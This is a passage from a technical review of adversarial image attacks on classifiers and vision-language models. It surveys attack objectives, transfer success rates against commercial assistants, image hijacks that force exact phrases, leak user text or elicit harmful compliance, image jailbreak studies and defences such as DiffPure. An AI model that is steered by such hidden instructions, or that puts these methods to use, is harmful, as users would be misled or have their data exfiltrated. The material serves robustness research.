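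Their remedy is to plant many small copies of the target across the picture. In each round, they divide the picture into a grid of 16 blocks and choose nine at random. Each block becomes a separate picture with everything else blanked out. The noise must then push all nine, and the whole picture, towards the same target:

$$\min_{\delta} \; L(f(x+\delta),\, t) + \sum_{i=1}^{9} L(f(B_i(x+\delta)),\, t)$$

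Here $B_i$ keeps one block and blanks the rest. The attacker varies place, one of the earlier axes of specificity, during optimisation, hoping that at least one copy falls where the victim's score depends on it. With VGG-16 as the surrogate, the share of ResNet-50's decisive area that also mattered on the surrogate rose from 38% to 65%.

Zeng and colleagues report that their method improves the logit attack's success rate by 28.8% to 300% in relative terms. The 28.8% gain came with ResNet-50 as surrogate, where average success over four victim models rose from 38.6% to 49.7%. The 300% gain came with Inception-v3 as surrogate, where success rose from 2.1% to only 8.4%. When the target was the least likely label, average success with ResNet-50 rose from 25.8% to 36.1%.

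The method works best when combined with clean feature mixup, a technique that mixes in features from other photographs during optimisation. Together they had an average success rate of 69.8% when transferring from ResNet-50. On Google Cloud Vision, with a robust surrogate and the same lenient scoring that Zhao and colleagues used, the combination placed the target among the returned labels for 47 of 100 photographs. The logit attack succeeded on 6 by itself and on 11 with the planted copies. The 47 is close to the 51 untargeted successes that Zhao and colleagues recorded on the service some years earlier, although the service may have changed since.

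### When the two models share no labels

Nearly all these experiments assume that the surrogate and victim models learned the same labels from the same data, which favors the attacker. A real attacker may have no available surrogate with a label for the target. Inkawhich, Liang and colleagues (2021) tested this case in *Can Targeted Adversarial Examples Transfer When the Source and Target Models Have…*.

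They first sent ordinary photographs from the surrogate's classes to the victim and recorded its outputs. If the victim has no label for lizards and usually classifies them as snakes, "lizard" can stand in for "snake". The attacker uses the surrogate to compute noise that pushes an image towards "lizard" and hopes that the victim outputs "snake". Finding such substitutes takes a limited number of queries, all with unaltered photographs, and an attacker could often guess the substitutes instead.

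For the main tests, Inkawhich and colleagues built 30 broad classes from ImageNet and trained the surrogates on 15 and the victims on the other 15, so the attacker had to use one of the surrogates' classes as a substitute for the target class. Noise optimized on the surrogates' output layer rarely worked. Noise that imitated the substitute class in the surrogates' intermediate layers worked much better. Its success rate, averaged over six victims, was 65% when "small vehicle" was the substitute for "large vehicle" and 57% when "lizard" was the substitute for "snake". But it was only 2% when "boat" was the substitute for "large vehicle", even though the victims often classified boats as large vehicles. Seven of the eleven pairs in this test exceeded 25%.

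In a second test with less related classes, the best pair reached 45%. Success also depended on the starting picture, as 84% of monkey pictures were classified as "snake" but only 32% of clothing pictures were. The attacks also worked to some extent with a longer list of labels. When the surrogates classified ImageNet's objects and the victims classified 365 kinds of scene, aiming at "mountain tent" produced "campsite" in 59.5% of cases, while aiming at "geyser" produced "hot spring" in 6.6%.

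These attacks ran for only ten rounds, so at least the output-layer figures may understate what that approach could do. Even so, the results show that targeted transfer does not require shared labels. The attacker still has to find a suitable substitute, which is a real restriction for someone who needs one particular output.

### The remaining gap in 2026

*Devling into Adversarial Transferability on Image Classification* (Wang, Ge and colleagues, 2026) tests dozens of attacks under one set of conditions, with 1,000 images, a budget of 16 brightness levels and ResNet-50 as the usual surrogate. Targeted attacks ran for 300 rounds and untargeted ones for 10. The table compares three targeted attacks with OPS, the strongest untargeted attack that generated its noise on ResNet-50. L2T, originally an untargeted method, learns which combination of image transformations to apply in each round.

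| Victim | Any error, OPS | Target label, L2T | Target label, Everywhere Attack | Target label, logit loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-16 | 98.8% | 80.5% | 64.2% | 22.8% |
| Inception-v3 | 98.7% | 79.4% | 44.5% | 19.4% |
| Swin | 96.3% | 84.3% | 54.7% | 10.5% |
| ViT | 90.6% | 41.5% | 23.0% | 2.4% |
| Adversarially trained model | 60.9% | 0.2% | 0.2% | 0.1% |
| DiffPure | 88.9% | 2.9% | 0.2% | 0.1% |

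L2T beats the Everywhere Attack on every ordinary victim in Wang and colleagues' results, although they name the Everywhere Attack as the best targeted method of its kind. On the first three victims in the table, L2T is within 12 to 20 percentage points of the best untargeted attack. Noise tuned to one target therefore does now transfer between undefended classifiers like these, and most of the gap seen in 2016 came from weak attacks. On ViT, the gap is still 49 points. Part of that may be due to the surrogate, since Springer and colleagues had gained about 30 points on the same type of victim by making the surrogate slightly robust.

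In the bottom two rows, by contrast, almost every targeted attack had a success rate near zero. These rows cover adversarial training and DiffPure, a defence that cleans a picture before the classifier processes it. The same defences did not prevent untargeted errors, and the adversarially trained model erred on about 40% of images even under the weakest attacks. OPS appears to be an exception, with targeted rates of 45% and 39%. But those rates are higher than its rates on any undefended victim, so a scoring error is a more likely explanation than real success against the defences.

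L2T still produced the target 87% of the time against HGD, a filter that removes noise from the input. Adversarial training stopped targeted transfer much more reliably, but Naseer and colleagues point out that it takes extra computing time and somewhat reduces accuracy on ordinary pictures, which gives developers a reason not to use it.

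## Do chosen concepts transfer to today's closed vision-language models?

Commercial assistants such as GPT, Claude and Gemini answer in free text, unlike the classifiers in these experiments, so attackers pick a target picture instead of a target label. The attacker alters a photo until several public models represent it much as they represent the target picture, then submits the altered photo to the closed model.

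### Matching a target picture

The public models are image encoders, mostly versions of CLIP. Given M surrogate encoders $f_1, \dots, f_M$ and a target picture $x_{tar}$, the attacker solves

$$\min_{\delta} \; \sum_{m=1}^{M} D\big(f_m(x+\delta),\, f_m(x_{tar})\big) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \|\delta\|_\infty \le \varepsilon$$

where D is the distance between two embeddings, usually 1 minus their cosine similarity. The objective contains no label and no text, so an attacker who wants an assistant to describe a street scene as a dog only has to supply a picture of a dog.

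A concept should transfer better in this way than a class label. A classifier's score for "marmoset" is a single number, which another classifier can compute from quite different features, whereas an embedding describes the whole picture. Li, Zhao and colleagues (2025) argue in *A Frustratingly Simple Yet Highly Effective Attack Baseline* that vision-language models all have to identify the main objects in a picture, whatever their training data. Noise that carries an object's features therefore has a good chance of working on an unknown model. The results of Inkawhich and colleagues on classifiers without shared labels also support this expectation. A concept is also an easier target because many outputs can express it; if the concept is a dog, any caption about a dog counts as a success.

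### From M-Attack to IAU-FOA

Early attacks of this kind rarely worked on commercial models. In the failed attacks, Li and colleagues found noise spread almost evenly over the picture, with no recognisable detail. The noise affected the models but didn't convey the target, and they often described the pictures in vague terms like "blurry" or "abstract". GPT-4o did so in 6% to 21% of failed attacks, depending on the method, and Gemini-2.0 in 45% to 76%.

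Their own method, M-Attack, adds one step. In every round, it crops a random piece covering between half and all of the altered photo, enlarges it to full size and moves its embedding towards the target's. Each piece must then convey the target without the rest of the photo, and detail builds up where the pieces overlap, mostly near the centre. Matching whole pictures brought the embeddings closer together on the surrogates but gave the lowest success on the commercial models. So a closer match on the surrogates can be a sign that the noise is too specific to them.

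Using three surrogates instead of one also raised success rates considerably, and attacks on different victims depended on different surrogates. Leaving out the largest CLIP model lowered success on GPT-4o from 95% to 66%. Attacks on Claude-3.5 depended most on the surrogate that divides pictures into the coarsest patches, and leaving it out lowered success from 26% to 3%.

M-Attack compares only one summary embedding per picture, but these encoders also compute features for each small patch. FOA-Attack, from Jia, Gao and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Attacks against Closed-Source MLLMs via Feature Optimal Alignment*, uses both. It groups the patches of each picture into a few clusters, which might correspond to fur, grass and sky, and looks for the cheapest way to pair the photo's clusters with the target's. Mathematicians call this an optimal transport problem, after the task of moving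 goods at the lowest cost. The loss on one surrogate is

$$L = 1 - \cos(X, Y) + \eta \sum_{a,b} C_{ab}\,\pi_{ab}$$

where X and Y are the two summary embeddings, $C_{ab}$ is the distance between cluster a of the photo and cluster b of the target, $\pi_{ab}$ is the share of a assigned to b, and η sets the weight of the patches.

Solving the pairing problem takes time. Wang, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Attacks Against MLLMs via Progressive Resolution Processing and Adaptive Feature Alignment*, measured 245 seconds per image for FOA-Attack and 105 for M-Attack. Their PRAF-Attack takes 109 seconds because it just keeps the patches that match best. It also starts from a coarse version of the target, sharpens it in stages, and matches features from the encoders' intermediate layers. Removing the intermediate layers caused the largest drop in average success on five models, from 81%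 to 63%.

FOA-Attack requires a match for every cluster, even if the photo has a sky and the target does not. *Visual-Invariance-Augmented Feature Optimal Alignment for Transferable Adversarial Attacks against Closed-Source MLLMs* (Jia, Qin and colleagues, 2026) introduces its successor, IAU-FOA, which lets clusters without a good match go partly unpaired. In every round, IAU-FOA also computes the noise on five copies of the photo, with brightness scaled by factors from a quarter to four and colour balance shifted at random. This should make the noise less dependent on how a particular encoder receives images.

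In a test of six commercial models on 100 image pairs, the full attack succeeded 85.5% of the time. The success rate fell to 67.5% without the brightness and colour changes, 69.2% without patch matching and 81.2% with the older form of pairing.

The benefit of weighting the surrogates is less clear. FOA-Attack gives less weight to a surrogate on which the match is improving quickly, whereas IAU-FOA gives it more, and each paper reports that its own rule helps. In the IAU-FOA test, random weights did slightly better than equal ones (81.7% against 80.0%). With so few pairs, differences of this size could be due to chance.

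Jia and colleagues also prove that, under certain conditions, one optimisation step with paired clusters brings the victim closer to the target than a step that matches every cluster with every other. The key condition is that bringing corresponding parts of the two pictures together on the surrogate also helps on the victim, while bringing unrelated parts together does not. This condition is close to the original hypothesis that models share visual features. The proof does not show that it holds for any closed model, and the evidence that it does comes from the success rates.

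### Results on eleven commercial models

For the main test of IAU-FOA, Jia and colleagues paired 1,000 photographs with 1,000 randomly chosen target photographs from another collection. They optimised the noise for 300 rounds on five surrogates, within the usual budget of 16 brightness levels. The surrogates were three CLIP encoders, the small vision-language model InternVL3-1B, and DINOv2, an encoder trained on images alone.

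They then asked each commercial model to describe the altered photo and the target picture, each in no more than 25 words. GPT-4o rated how similar the two captions were in meaning, from 0 to 1. They counted an attack as successful if the rating was at least 0.5.

| Victim | AnyAttack | M-Attack | FOA-Attack | MPCAttack | IAU-FOA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini-3.5-Flash | 0.4% | 30.9% | 34.0% | 67.3% | 77.6% |
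| Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite | 0.4% | 31.2% | 34.2% | 67.5% | 78.9% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.9% | 28.5% | 35.0% | 45.3% | 69.6% |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.5% | 21.9% | 29.6% | 39.0% | 67.2% |
| Claude-Sonnet-4.6 | 0.8% | 42.5% | 47.4% | 62.1% | 74.4% |
| Claude-Opus-4.8 | 0.6% | 53.5% | 58.1% | 72.4% | 82.2% |
| Average | 0.6% | 34.8% | 39.7% | 58.9% | 75.0% |

AnyAttack, which trains a network to produce the noise, scores near zero. Its scores would be higher if captions of unrelated photographs often reached 0.5 by accident, so the 75.0% for IAU-FOA is almost entirely real transfer of the target's content.

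IAU-FOA's lead over M-Attack and FOA-Attack may be partly due to better surrogates. Jia and colleagues write that these attacks used the same five surrogates as theirs, but the results make this doubtful. Wang and colleagues found that M-Attack succeeded against an open model, InternVL3-78B, 43% of the time with its original three surrogates and 66% with the five. The IAU-FOA paper reports 44% for M-Attack on this model, close to the three-surrogate result, and its figure for FOA-Attack also matches the three-surrogate version. MPCAttack, which combines features from differently trained encoders, uses the five by default, so the 16-point lead over MPCAttack better measures what the new method adds.

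In August 2026, Jia and colleagues repeated the test on five newer models.

| Victim | MPCAttack | IAU-FOA |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6-Luna | 25.0% | 55.7% |
| GPT-5.6-Terra | 29.9% | 59.6% |
| GPT-5.6-Sol | 31.5% | 61.4% |
| Claude-Opus-5 | 68.3% | 75.6% |
| Gemini-3.7-Flash | 71.3% | 81.2% |
| Average | 45.2% | 66.7% |

IAU-FOA's average success rate was about 8 points lower on the five newer models than on the first six. More than half of that drop arises because three of the five newer models are GPT models, which were already the hardest to attack in the first group. If each company counts equally, the average falls only from 75.0% to 71.9%. The newer GPT models were harder to attack than the earlier ones, with average success falling from 68% to 59%, while Gemini-3.7-Flash was slightly easier to attack than Gemini-3.5-Flash.

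The August results are also more realistic, because the five newer models were not used to choose the attack's settings. Jia and colleagues had chosen those settings by comparing results on the first six models, which an attacker could do only by sending those models many trial images.

Targets that differed more from the original photo were only slightly harder to reach. In attacks on the first six models, the average CLIP similarity between the original and target pictures was 0.475 for successful attacks and 0.466 for failed ones. For classifiers, by contrast, the labels a model considered least likely had been much harder to reach.

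### What does a similarity of 0.5 mean?

Under its instructions, the judge gives 0.5 to 0.7 to captions with the same subject but a different perspective or missing details, and 0.3 to 0.5 to captions that share only a general theme. It must also ignore small differences in detail. A success in the tables above therefore means that the model's caption has the same main subject as the target picture, not that it gives a particular description of it.

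Li and colleagues labelled each target picture with several keywords, such as "kid", "eating" and "cake", to measure how much of its detail GPT-4o missed when captioning M-Attack images. The captions matched at least one keyword in 82% of cases and at least half of them in 54%, but all of them in only 13%.

Wang and colleagues repeated their scoring with higher thresholds. The table shows how quickly success falls as the captions have to agree more closely.

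| Similarity threshold | M-Attack on GPT-4o | M-Attack on GPT-5.4 | PRAF-Attack on GPT-4o | PRAF-Attack on GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 68.1% | 23.0% | 92.5% | 60.8% |
| 0.6 | 47.8% | 9.8% | 81.4% | 40.8% |
| 0.7 | 38.3% | 6.5% | 73.7% | 31.8% |
| 0.8 | 22.4% | 2.1% | 54.3% | 17.7% |
| 0.9 | 6.4% | 0.2% | 20.6% | 3.0% |

The bottom row is a strict test, because even two accurate captions of the same picture might not reach 0.9. But the drop in success between 0.5 and 0.7 matters to an attacker who needs the output to get more than the subject right. On GPT-5.4, PRAF-Attack lost almost half its successes over that range.

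The attacker also has limited control over which part of the target picture transfers. *Text-Guided Gradient Refinement*, by Huang, Luo and colleagues, generates the target picture from a text. In one example, the text described a luggage cart, but the caption of the M-Attack image mentioned a distorted cityscape, which came from the background of the generated picture.

Their remedy is to move the altered photo towards the text as well as the picture. These two aims increasingly conflict. The picture's gradient opposed the text's gradient in 15.5% of samples in the first round and 83.5% in the last. Huang and colleagues therefore remove the part of the picture's gradient that opposes the text. On GPT-4o, with a lenient threshold of 0.3, the success rate was 82% with the picture alone, 92% with the two gradients simply added together, and 96% with the opposing part removed.

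PRAF-Attack works less well when the target picture is mostly dense text and the original photo has bold, contrasting patterns. All these tests use a single request, to describe the image, and try to replace the whole subject. None covers a fine-grained target, such as the seller's "leather", or an exact phrase.

### Why did M-Attack's success rate fall?

M-Attack became known for success rates above 90%, including 95% on GPT-4o, but it averages only 34.8% in the IAU-FOA comparison, which used different scoring and different models.

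The 95% came from 100 photographs and a threshold of 0.3, which a shared theme can satisfy. When Li and colleagues used 1,000 photographs, success on GPT-4o fell from 86.8% at a threshold of 0.3 to 61.4% at 0.5. AnyAttack's success fell even more, from 41.9% to 8.2%.

The success rate fell even more between OpenAI's models. With the threshold still at 0.5, Wang and colleagues found that M-Attack succeeded 68.1% of the time on GPT-4o but 23.0% on GPT-5.4. Jia and colleagues report nearly the same rate for GPT-5.4, 21.9%, though the two teams share a member.

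But newer models are not generally harder to attack. With the threshold at 0.5, M-Attack succeeded only 5.5% of the time on Claude-3.5 in the original tests, but in Wang and colleagues' tests it succeeded 44.2% of the time on Claude-4.6 and 52.7% on Claude-4.7. Its success rate on Gemini stayed at about 44% from version 2.0 to 2.5, then fell to about 30%. The headline rates above 90% applied only to OpenAI's models. Even with the lenient threshold, the original tests on 100 photographs gave 78% for Gemini-2.0 and 29% for Claude-3.5, so an average across companies would have been well below 95%.

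Models that reason at length before answering were about as vulnerable as the others. M-Attack reached 94% on OpenAI's o1. On Claude-3.7, it reached 35% with extended thinking and 37% without it. Li and colleagues suggest that the reasoning takes place entirely in text, after the same vision component has processed the picture.

The companies do not disclose what made the later GPT models harder for M-Attack to fool, but it protected them much less against newer attacks, since PRAF-Attack succeeded on GPT-5.4 in 60.8% of cases and IAU-FOA in 67.2%. An old attack's low success rate on a new model is therefore poor evidence that the model is robust. MPCAttack's success rates of 25% to 32% on the GPT-5.6 models are poor evidence for the same reason, as IAU-FOA succeeded about twice as often on those models.

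### Filters and fainter noise

A company could try to filter the noise out of each picture before its model receives it. Jia and colleagues tested six such filters on 100 pairs and averaged the results over the first six commercial models.

| Filter | IAU-FOA's success rate |
|---|---|
| None | 85.5% |
| JPEG compression | 80.3% |
| Fewer colour levels | 77.8% |
| Total-variation smoothing | 73.7% |
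| ComDefend (learned compression) | 61.8% |
| Median filter | 60.5% |
| DISCO (learned restoration) | 58.7% |
| Average of the six filters | 68.8% |

The average drop of about 17 points is more informative than the rates, because these 100 pairs were easier than the full set of 1,000. Without a filter, IAU-FOA and both older attacks in this test scored about 10 points higher on them. JPEG compression, which many pictures undergo anyway, barely affected the attack. The median filter, which replaces each pixel with the middle value of its neighbourhood, weakened it much more. But it also removes fine detail from unaltered pictures, and Jia and colleagues did not measure how that affects the models' ordinary answers.

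DiffPure, the cleaning method that had almost eliminated targeted transfer between classifiers, was less effective on vision-language models. Wang and colleagues tested it on four open models, where it lowered M-Attack's success rate from 61% to 14% but PRAF-Attack's only from 89% to 43%. The comparison with classifiers is rough because the attacks and scoring differ, but a defence that stops noise aimed at a class label may not stop noise that carries the features of a whole picture.

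Fainter noise reduces success more than most of these filters do. Halving the noise budget to 8 brightness levels lowered M-Attack's success at the 0.3 threshold from 95% to 82% on GPT-4o and from 78% to 46% on Gemini-2.0. At 4 levels, success was 26% on GPT-4o and 11% on Gemini-2.0. An attacker whose altered photo must pass close human inspection may therefore have a much lower success rate than those in the tables.

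## What happens when the target is an exact phrase or behaviour?

Far fewer outputs count as success when an attacker wants an assistant to print one web address, or to follow a hidden instruction whatever the user asks, than when the attacker only needs a caption about a dog. A language model writes in tokens, which are words or parts of words, and the probability of a phrase is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each given the ones before it. If noise raises the probability of every token in a 12-token phrase to 90%, a model that samples tokens in proportion to their probabilities will write the whole phrase only about 28% of the time.

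### Full control of an open model

White-box access is enough to overcome this difficulty. Bailey, Ong and colleagues (2023), in *Image Hijacks*, attacked LLaVA, an open vision-language model that combines a CLIP encoder with the language model Llama 2. Their attack adds up the loss over a set C of user requests, as Luo and colleagues' later did, but the wanted output B(c) can vary with the request c:

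$$\min_{\delta} \; \sum_{c \in C} L\big(f(x+\delta,\, c),\, B(c)\big)$$

If B(c) is the same for every request, the target is one fixed phrase. If B(c) varies with the request, the target is a behaviour. Bailey and colleagues tried one phrase and three behaviours:

- The model's whole output had to match a chosen sentence containing a web address, character for character, on 1,000 requests not used in the optimisation.
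- The model had to write a correctly formatted command that would email the user's own text to the attacker.
- The model had to make a reasonable effort to comply with harmful requests.
- The model had to answer 20 questions as though the Eiffel Tower stood in Rome.

| Noise budget (of 255 levels) | Exact phrase | Leaked text | Harmful request | False fact |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0% | 0% | 8% | 0% |
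| 4 | 94% | 80% | 76% | 0% |
| 8 | 99% | 73% | 92% | 5% |
| 16 | 99% | 90% | 92% | 10% |
| 32 | 100% | 96% | 90% | 40% |

The exact phrase was the narrowest of the four targets, but it was the easiest to reach once the noise limit was 4 levels or more. The false fact was the hardest, and the attack succeeded on only 85% of the questions even with no limit on the noise. Unlike the phrase, which is the same every time, a false fact has to change each answer differently. For example, when asked which river runs beside the tower, the model had to name the Tiber.

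An attacker who controls only part of a screenshot can also make the model output the phrase. A square covering 7% of the screenshot worked 95% of the time when its position was fixed. When the position varied, a square covering about 29% never worked, but one covering 51% worked 98% of the time.

None of this control transferred. Images made on LLaVA never produced the phrase on BLIP-2, another open model, nor did images made on BLIP-2 work on LLaVA. Bailey and colleagues then optimised one image on LLaVA and InstructBLIP together. It produced the phrase 99.8% of the time on LLaVA and 80.6% on InstructBLIP, but never on BLIP-2, even though they had picked the settings that gave the lowest loss on BLIP-2.

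The image did have some effect on BLIP-2, where the loss fell from about 5 to between 3 and 4. If that loss is an average per token, as is usual, the typical probability of a correct token rose from under 1% to between 2% and 5%. This made the phrase more likely, but nowhere near likely enough for the model to produce it. The test was also small, with two surrogate models and one victim model.

Bailey and colleagues point out that the attacks that had already transferred to closed models changed what a picture seems to show, whereas their own attack hides an instruction in the picture. They also tried the method used for concepts, but could not bring the picture's embedding close enough to that of the instruction's text to affect the model's behaviour.

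### How often does the chosen phrase appear?

Liu and Lao found that adding noise to pictures often changed a model's reply but almost never made it produce the target phrase. They combined seven target phrases, seven pictures and fifteen harmless requests, and compared the replies of four small open models with and without noise. The noise stayed within 16 brightness levels.

| Outcome | Share of 6,615 pairs |
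|---|---|
| The wording of the reply changed | 66.4% |
| A judge model found a substantial change in the reply | 46.6% |
| Any trace of the chosen content appeared | 0.756% (50 pairs) |
| The phrase or a close equivalent appeared | 0.287% (19 pairs) |
| The phrase appeared verbatim | 0.030% (2 pairs) |

The ratio between the first and third rows is almost 90 to 1. The first row is a generous measure of disturbance because software compared the two replies character by character, so it counted many that were only reworded. By the judge's stricter measure, the ratio is still about 60 to 1.

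Much of the gap comes from the method's second stage, so the result does not show that exact phrases are nearly impossible to deliver. In the first stage, Liu and Lao optimised an abstract-looking picture until it pushed two to four models towards the phrase. In the second, they passed this picture through AnyAttack's ready-made network, which converts a picture into faint noise that an attacker can add to any photo. The network was not trained to preserve wording. In the surviving cases, a model wrote about an "account number" when the target was a card number, or gave a different email address from the chosen one.

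Bailey and colleagues had produced an exact phrase 99% of the time with the same noise budget by optimising the final image directly. The comparison is rough because the models and phrases differ, but both targets were exact phrases, so the narrowness of the target is unlikely to explain the drop from 99% to 0.03%. The 0.03% result also cannot explain failures of transfer, because every model tested was also one of the surrogates used to make the noise.

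BLIP-2's replies did not change in any of its 2,205 pairs, even though it was a surrogate. Liu and Lao suggest that the second stage removed whatever affected BLIP-2, that the model shrinks and condenses pictures too much for the noise to survive, or that the other surrogates dominated the optimisation. Showing BLIP-2 the first-stage picture directly would help separate these explanations, but they did not run that test. Excluding BLIP-2 from the results raises both the share of changed replies and the share with a trace of the target by half, so the ratio between them stays the same.

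The kind of picture mattered less than Liu and Lao suggest. Counting all 50 traces, the rate was 0.77% for the four screenshots and documents and 0.74% for the three ordinary photos. A scanned bill had the most traces (13), a photo of a dog had 8, and a screenshot of a chat had none. Liu and Lao report that successes cluster on screenshots and scanned documents, where a web address or an account number would not look out of place, and this is true of the clearest cases. In one verbatim success, the model described a screenshot of computer code as a web browser showing the chosen address.

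Liu and Lao also uploaded the successful code screenshot to GPT-4o by hand. The model mentioned distortion in the picture and read the code correctly, but did not give the address. They kept no transcript, and one failed attempt cannot establish a transfer rate.

### Attacks on safety training across 40 models

A jailbreak is an input that makes a model comply with requests that its safety training taught it to refuse. Schaeffer, Valentine and colleagues (2025), in *Failures to Find Transferable Image Jailbreaks Between Vision-Language Models*, looked for single images that would do this for many harmful requests and on many models. They used more than 40 open models and built 18 of them for the purpose. For requests $q_n$ paired with compliant responses $r_n$, and surrogate models m, they solved

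$$\min_{x} \; -\sum_{n} \sum_{m} \log p_m(r_n \mid q_n,\, x)$$

The images always worked on the surrogates, usually within 500 rounds of optimisation, and they also worked on requests not used in the optimisation. They had little or no effect on any other model, whether or not it shared an image encoder or a language model with the surrogate, and regardless of how much safety training the surrogate had received.

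Using more surrogate models did not improve transfer either. Schaeffer and colleagues optimised images on three groups of eight models, and each image jailbroke all eight models in its group but none outside it. Extra surrogates had considerably improved targeted transfer among the ImageNet classifiers of 2016, though.

Jailbreaking eight models together took about as many rounds as jailbreaking one. Schaeffer and colleagues suspect that images give the optimiser too much freedom. A picture of 512 by 512 pixels can take roughly 10 to the power of two million forms, compared with at most about 10 to the power of 100 for a typical text attack. So the optimiser can find an image that jailbreaks each of the eight models separately, without exploiting anything they have in common. This can only be part of the explanation, because attacks on concepts also have an immense number of possible images,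 yet they transfer.

Attacks transferred partially in two settings, both between near-copies of one model. Schaeffer and colleagues had Claude 3 Opus rate how harmful and helpful the replies were.

In the first setting, the victims started from the same weights as the surrogate and were trained on the same data plus one or two extra datasets. Their rating rose from about 15% to between 40% and 60%, compared with 87.5% on the surrogate.

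The second setting used later versions of the surrogate itself. An image optimised after one pass through the training data became less effective as training continued. After three passes, the model's rating was about 40%, not far above its rating of about 30% without an attack.

When Schaeffer and colleagues optimised an image against eight such near-copies at once, it worked on a ninth almost as well as any attack could. An attacker could use this method against a company that had lightly adapted an open model, but attackers have no comparable set of near-copies of GPT or Claude.

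Even that attack failed on one near-copy. Vision-language models of this type have a connector, or projector, that converts the encoder's output into a form the language model can process. In most of the near-copies, the connector and the language model were trained together from the start. In the resistant one, the connector was trained alone first, and no image transferred to it even though it began with the same weights as the others. This suggests that transfer depends heavily on how a model passes images to its language model.

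Schaeffer and colleagues leave open the possibility of transferable image jailbreaks. They did not have the resources to test more sophisticated methods, and targeted attacks on classifiers had also looked hopeless until the methods improved. According to the AI-testing company Promptfoo, a later attack called UltraBreak transfers from open models to closed ones, and it optimises for the meaning of the reply instead of its exact tokens. For text attacks on language models, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) found in *Guiding not Forcing* that loosening an over-specified target text raised average success on other models from 18.4% to 50.3%. Attackers who demand exact wording when they don't need it may therefore make their attacks much less likely to transfer.

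### Two networks that compute the same function

In *Understanding Adversarial Transfer*, Gupta, Schaeffer and colleagues propose that noise added to a model's input can transfer, while noise added to its internal representation usually cannot. They prove this for a simple case. This could explain why an image fails on a model that shares its encoder with the surrogate.

The first network converts an input x into a list of H numbers, its representation φ(x). It then multiplies each number by a weight and adds up the results:

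$$f(x) = w \cdot \phi(x)$$

The second network holds the same information in a different form. An invertible matrix Q relates the two representations, and the second network's weights compensate for the difference:

$$\tilde{\phi}(x) = Q^{-1}\phi(x), \qquad \tilde{w} = Q^{T}w$$

Multiplying these together cancels Q, so both networks give the same output for every input:

$$\tilde{f}(x) = w^{T} Q\, Q^{-1} \phi(x) = w \cdot \phi(x) = f(x)$$

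Adding noise δ to an input x produces another input, x + δ. Both networks give the same output for every input, so the noise affects them identically and the attack transfers perfectly.

Suppose the attacker instead adds a list of numbers r directly to the representation. The first network's output changes by w · r. The second network's output changes by

$$\tilde{w} \cdot r = w \cdot (Q r)$$

The two changes are equal for every r only if $w^{T}Q = w^{T}$, which means that Q leaves w, the direction the output depends on, unchanged. An arbitrary Q does not meet this condition.

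For example, suppose the first network has the representation (3, 5) and the weights (1, 0), so its output is 3. Let Q be a quarter turn, which gives the second network the representation (5, −3), the weights (0, −1) and the same output. The attacker adds (2, 0) to both representations. The first network now has (5, 5) and outputs 5. The second has (7, −3) and still outputs 3, because the number that changed has a weight of zero. If the attacker had instead changed the input so that the first representation became (5, 5), the second would have become (5, −5), and both outputs would have been 5.

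With long representations, a random Q almost always spoils the attack. If Q is a random rotation or reflection, the most effective noise of a given length points along w. The ratio R of its effect on the second network to its effect on the first is then the cosine of the angle between w and Qw. In a space with many dimensions, two random directions are nearly perpendicular, and the average size of R is about

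$$\mathbb{E}|R| \approx \sqrt{\frac{2}{\pi H}}$$

For H = 1,000, the second network's output moves on average only √(2/3,142), or about 0.025, times as far as the first's, and half the time it moves in the wrong direction. The proof also shows that the chance of getting at least a tenth of the original effect is at most about 1.4%.

Gupta and colleagues acknowledge that real networks differ by more than a rotation, so they also tested the idea by training ten image classifiers that differed only in their random starting weights. Noise added to the pixels made other networks assign pictures to a chosen class about as often as the surrogates did, or slightly less often. Noise added to the internal layers rarely transferred, though it occasionally did at the first layer.

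Gupta and colleagues found similar results in language models when they placed optimised lists of numbers in front of a request, where word representations would normally go. These seldom affected independently developed models, but they did transfer between 13 versions of one Llama 3 model that had received different amounts and kinds of extra training. The average cosine similarity between the representations of any two versions was above 0.9, compared with less than 0.05 for independent models. *Jailbreak Transferability Emerges from Shared Representations* also reports more transfer between models with more similar representations, across 20 open models and 33 jailbreaks.

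### Does an image count as internal noise?

To explain the failed image jailbreaks, Gupta and colleagues also treat a picture as if it were noise on a vision-language model's representation. The conference version of their paper, *Understanding Adversarial Transfer Across Modalities*, justifies this step on the grounds that text enters through a shared set of discrete tokens, while each model converts pictures with its own projector.

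This step does not follow from the proof. An attacker who alters a photo changes its pixels, and every model receives those same pixels. That change is input noise in the proof's terms, and Gupta and colleagues treat it that way when the victim is an image classifier. If two vision-language models computed the same function of pixels and text, the first half of the proof would guarantee that image jailbreaks transfer between them. The failures to transfer show that the models respond differently to these pictures, but the proof does not explain why.

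Attacks on concepts are stronger evidence against the step. They add faint noise to an image's pixels, and the best of them succeeds on most attempts against commercial models. *Pushing the Frontier of Black-Box LVLM Attacks via Fine-Grained Detail Targeting* (2026) reports improvements over M-Attack on models as recent as GPT-6 Astra and Claude Sonnet 5.5. If pictures in general behaved like noise on a model's internals, these attacks should fail too.

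A narrower version of the claim fits both sets of results. Developers train each projector on ordinary pictures and their descriptions, so every projector, whatever its weights, learns to convert the encoder's features for a dog into something its own language model treats as a dog. An attack that makes a photo resemble a dog to the encoder can rely on this conversion in every model. An attack optimised for a phrase or a jailbreak may instead rely on combinations of features that no ordinary picture produces, and training does not push different projectors to convert those combinations in the same way.

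This account is an inference, but several findings support it. Models that share an encoder encode a picture identically, so when a jailbreak works on only one of them, the difference must arise later, in the projector or the language model. The resistant near-copy in Schaeffer and colleagues' tests differed in how its projector was trained. Gupta and colleagues skipped the projector and optimised the numbers it would normally pass to the language model, and the resulting jailbreaks transferred to other models.

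Gupta and colleagues note that some image attacks on vision-language models do transfer, for reasons that are unclear. Some of these attacks put meaningful content in the picture. Others only make a model's language more toxic, without making the model obey instructions. Still others aim at one particular result, whereas the failed jailbreaks had to work for any harmful request. This last difference matters for the objection to targeted attacks, because the jailbreaks may have failed because they had to work across many requests, not because they aimed at a narrow output.

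### Choosing the answer to one question

Many attackers, like the seller who wants "leather", need only one wrong answer to one question. They don't need the model to mistake the subject of the whole picture or produce a fixed phrase.

Noise aimed at a picture's main object does not automatically make a model produce an exact phrase or behaviour. In *On the Robustness of Large Multimodal Models Against Image Adversarial Attacks* (2023), one attack cut an image encoder's accuracy from 89% to 0.15%, but LLaVA still answered 45% of questions about the pictures correctly, down from 78%. The noise did more damage when the question was about the attacked object than when it was about something else.

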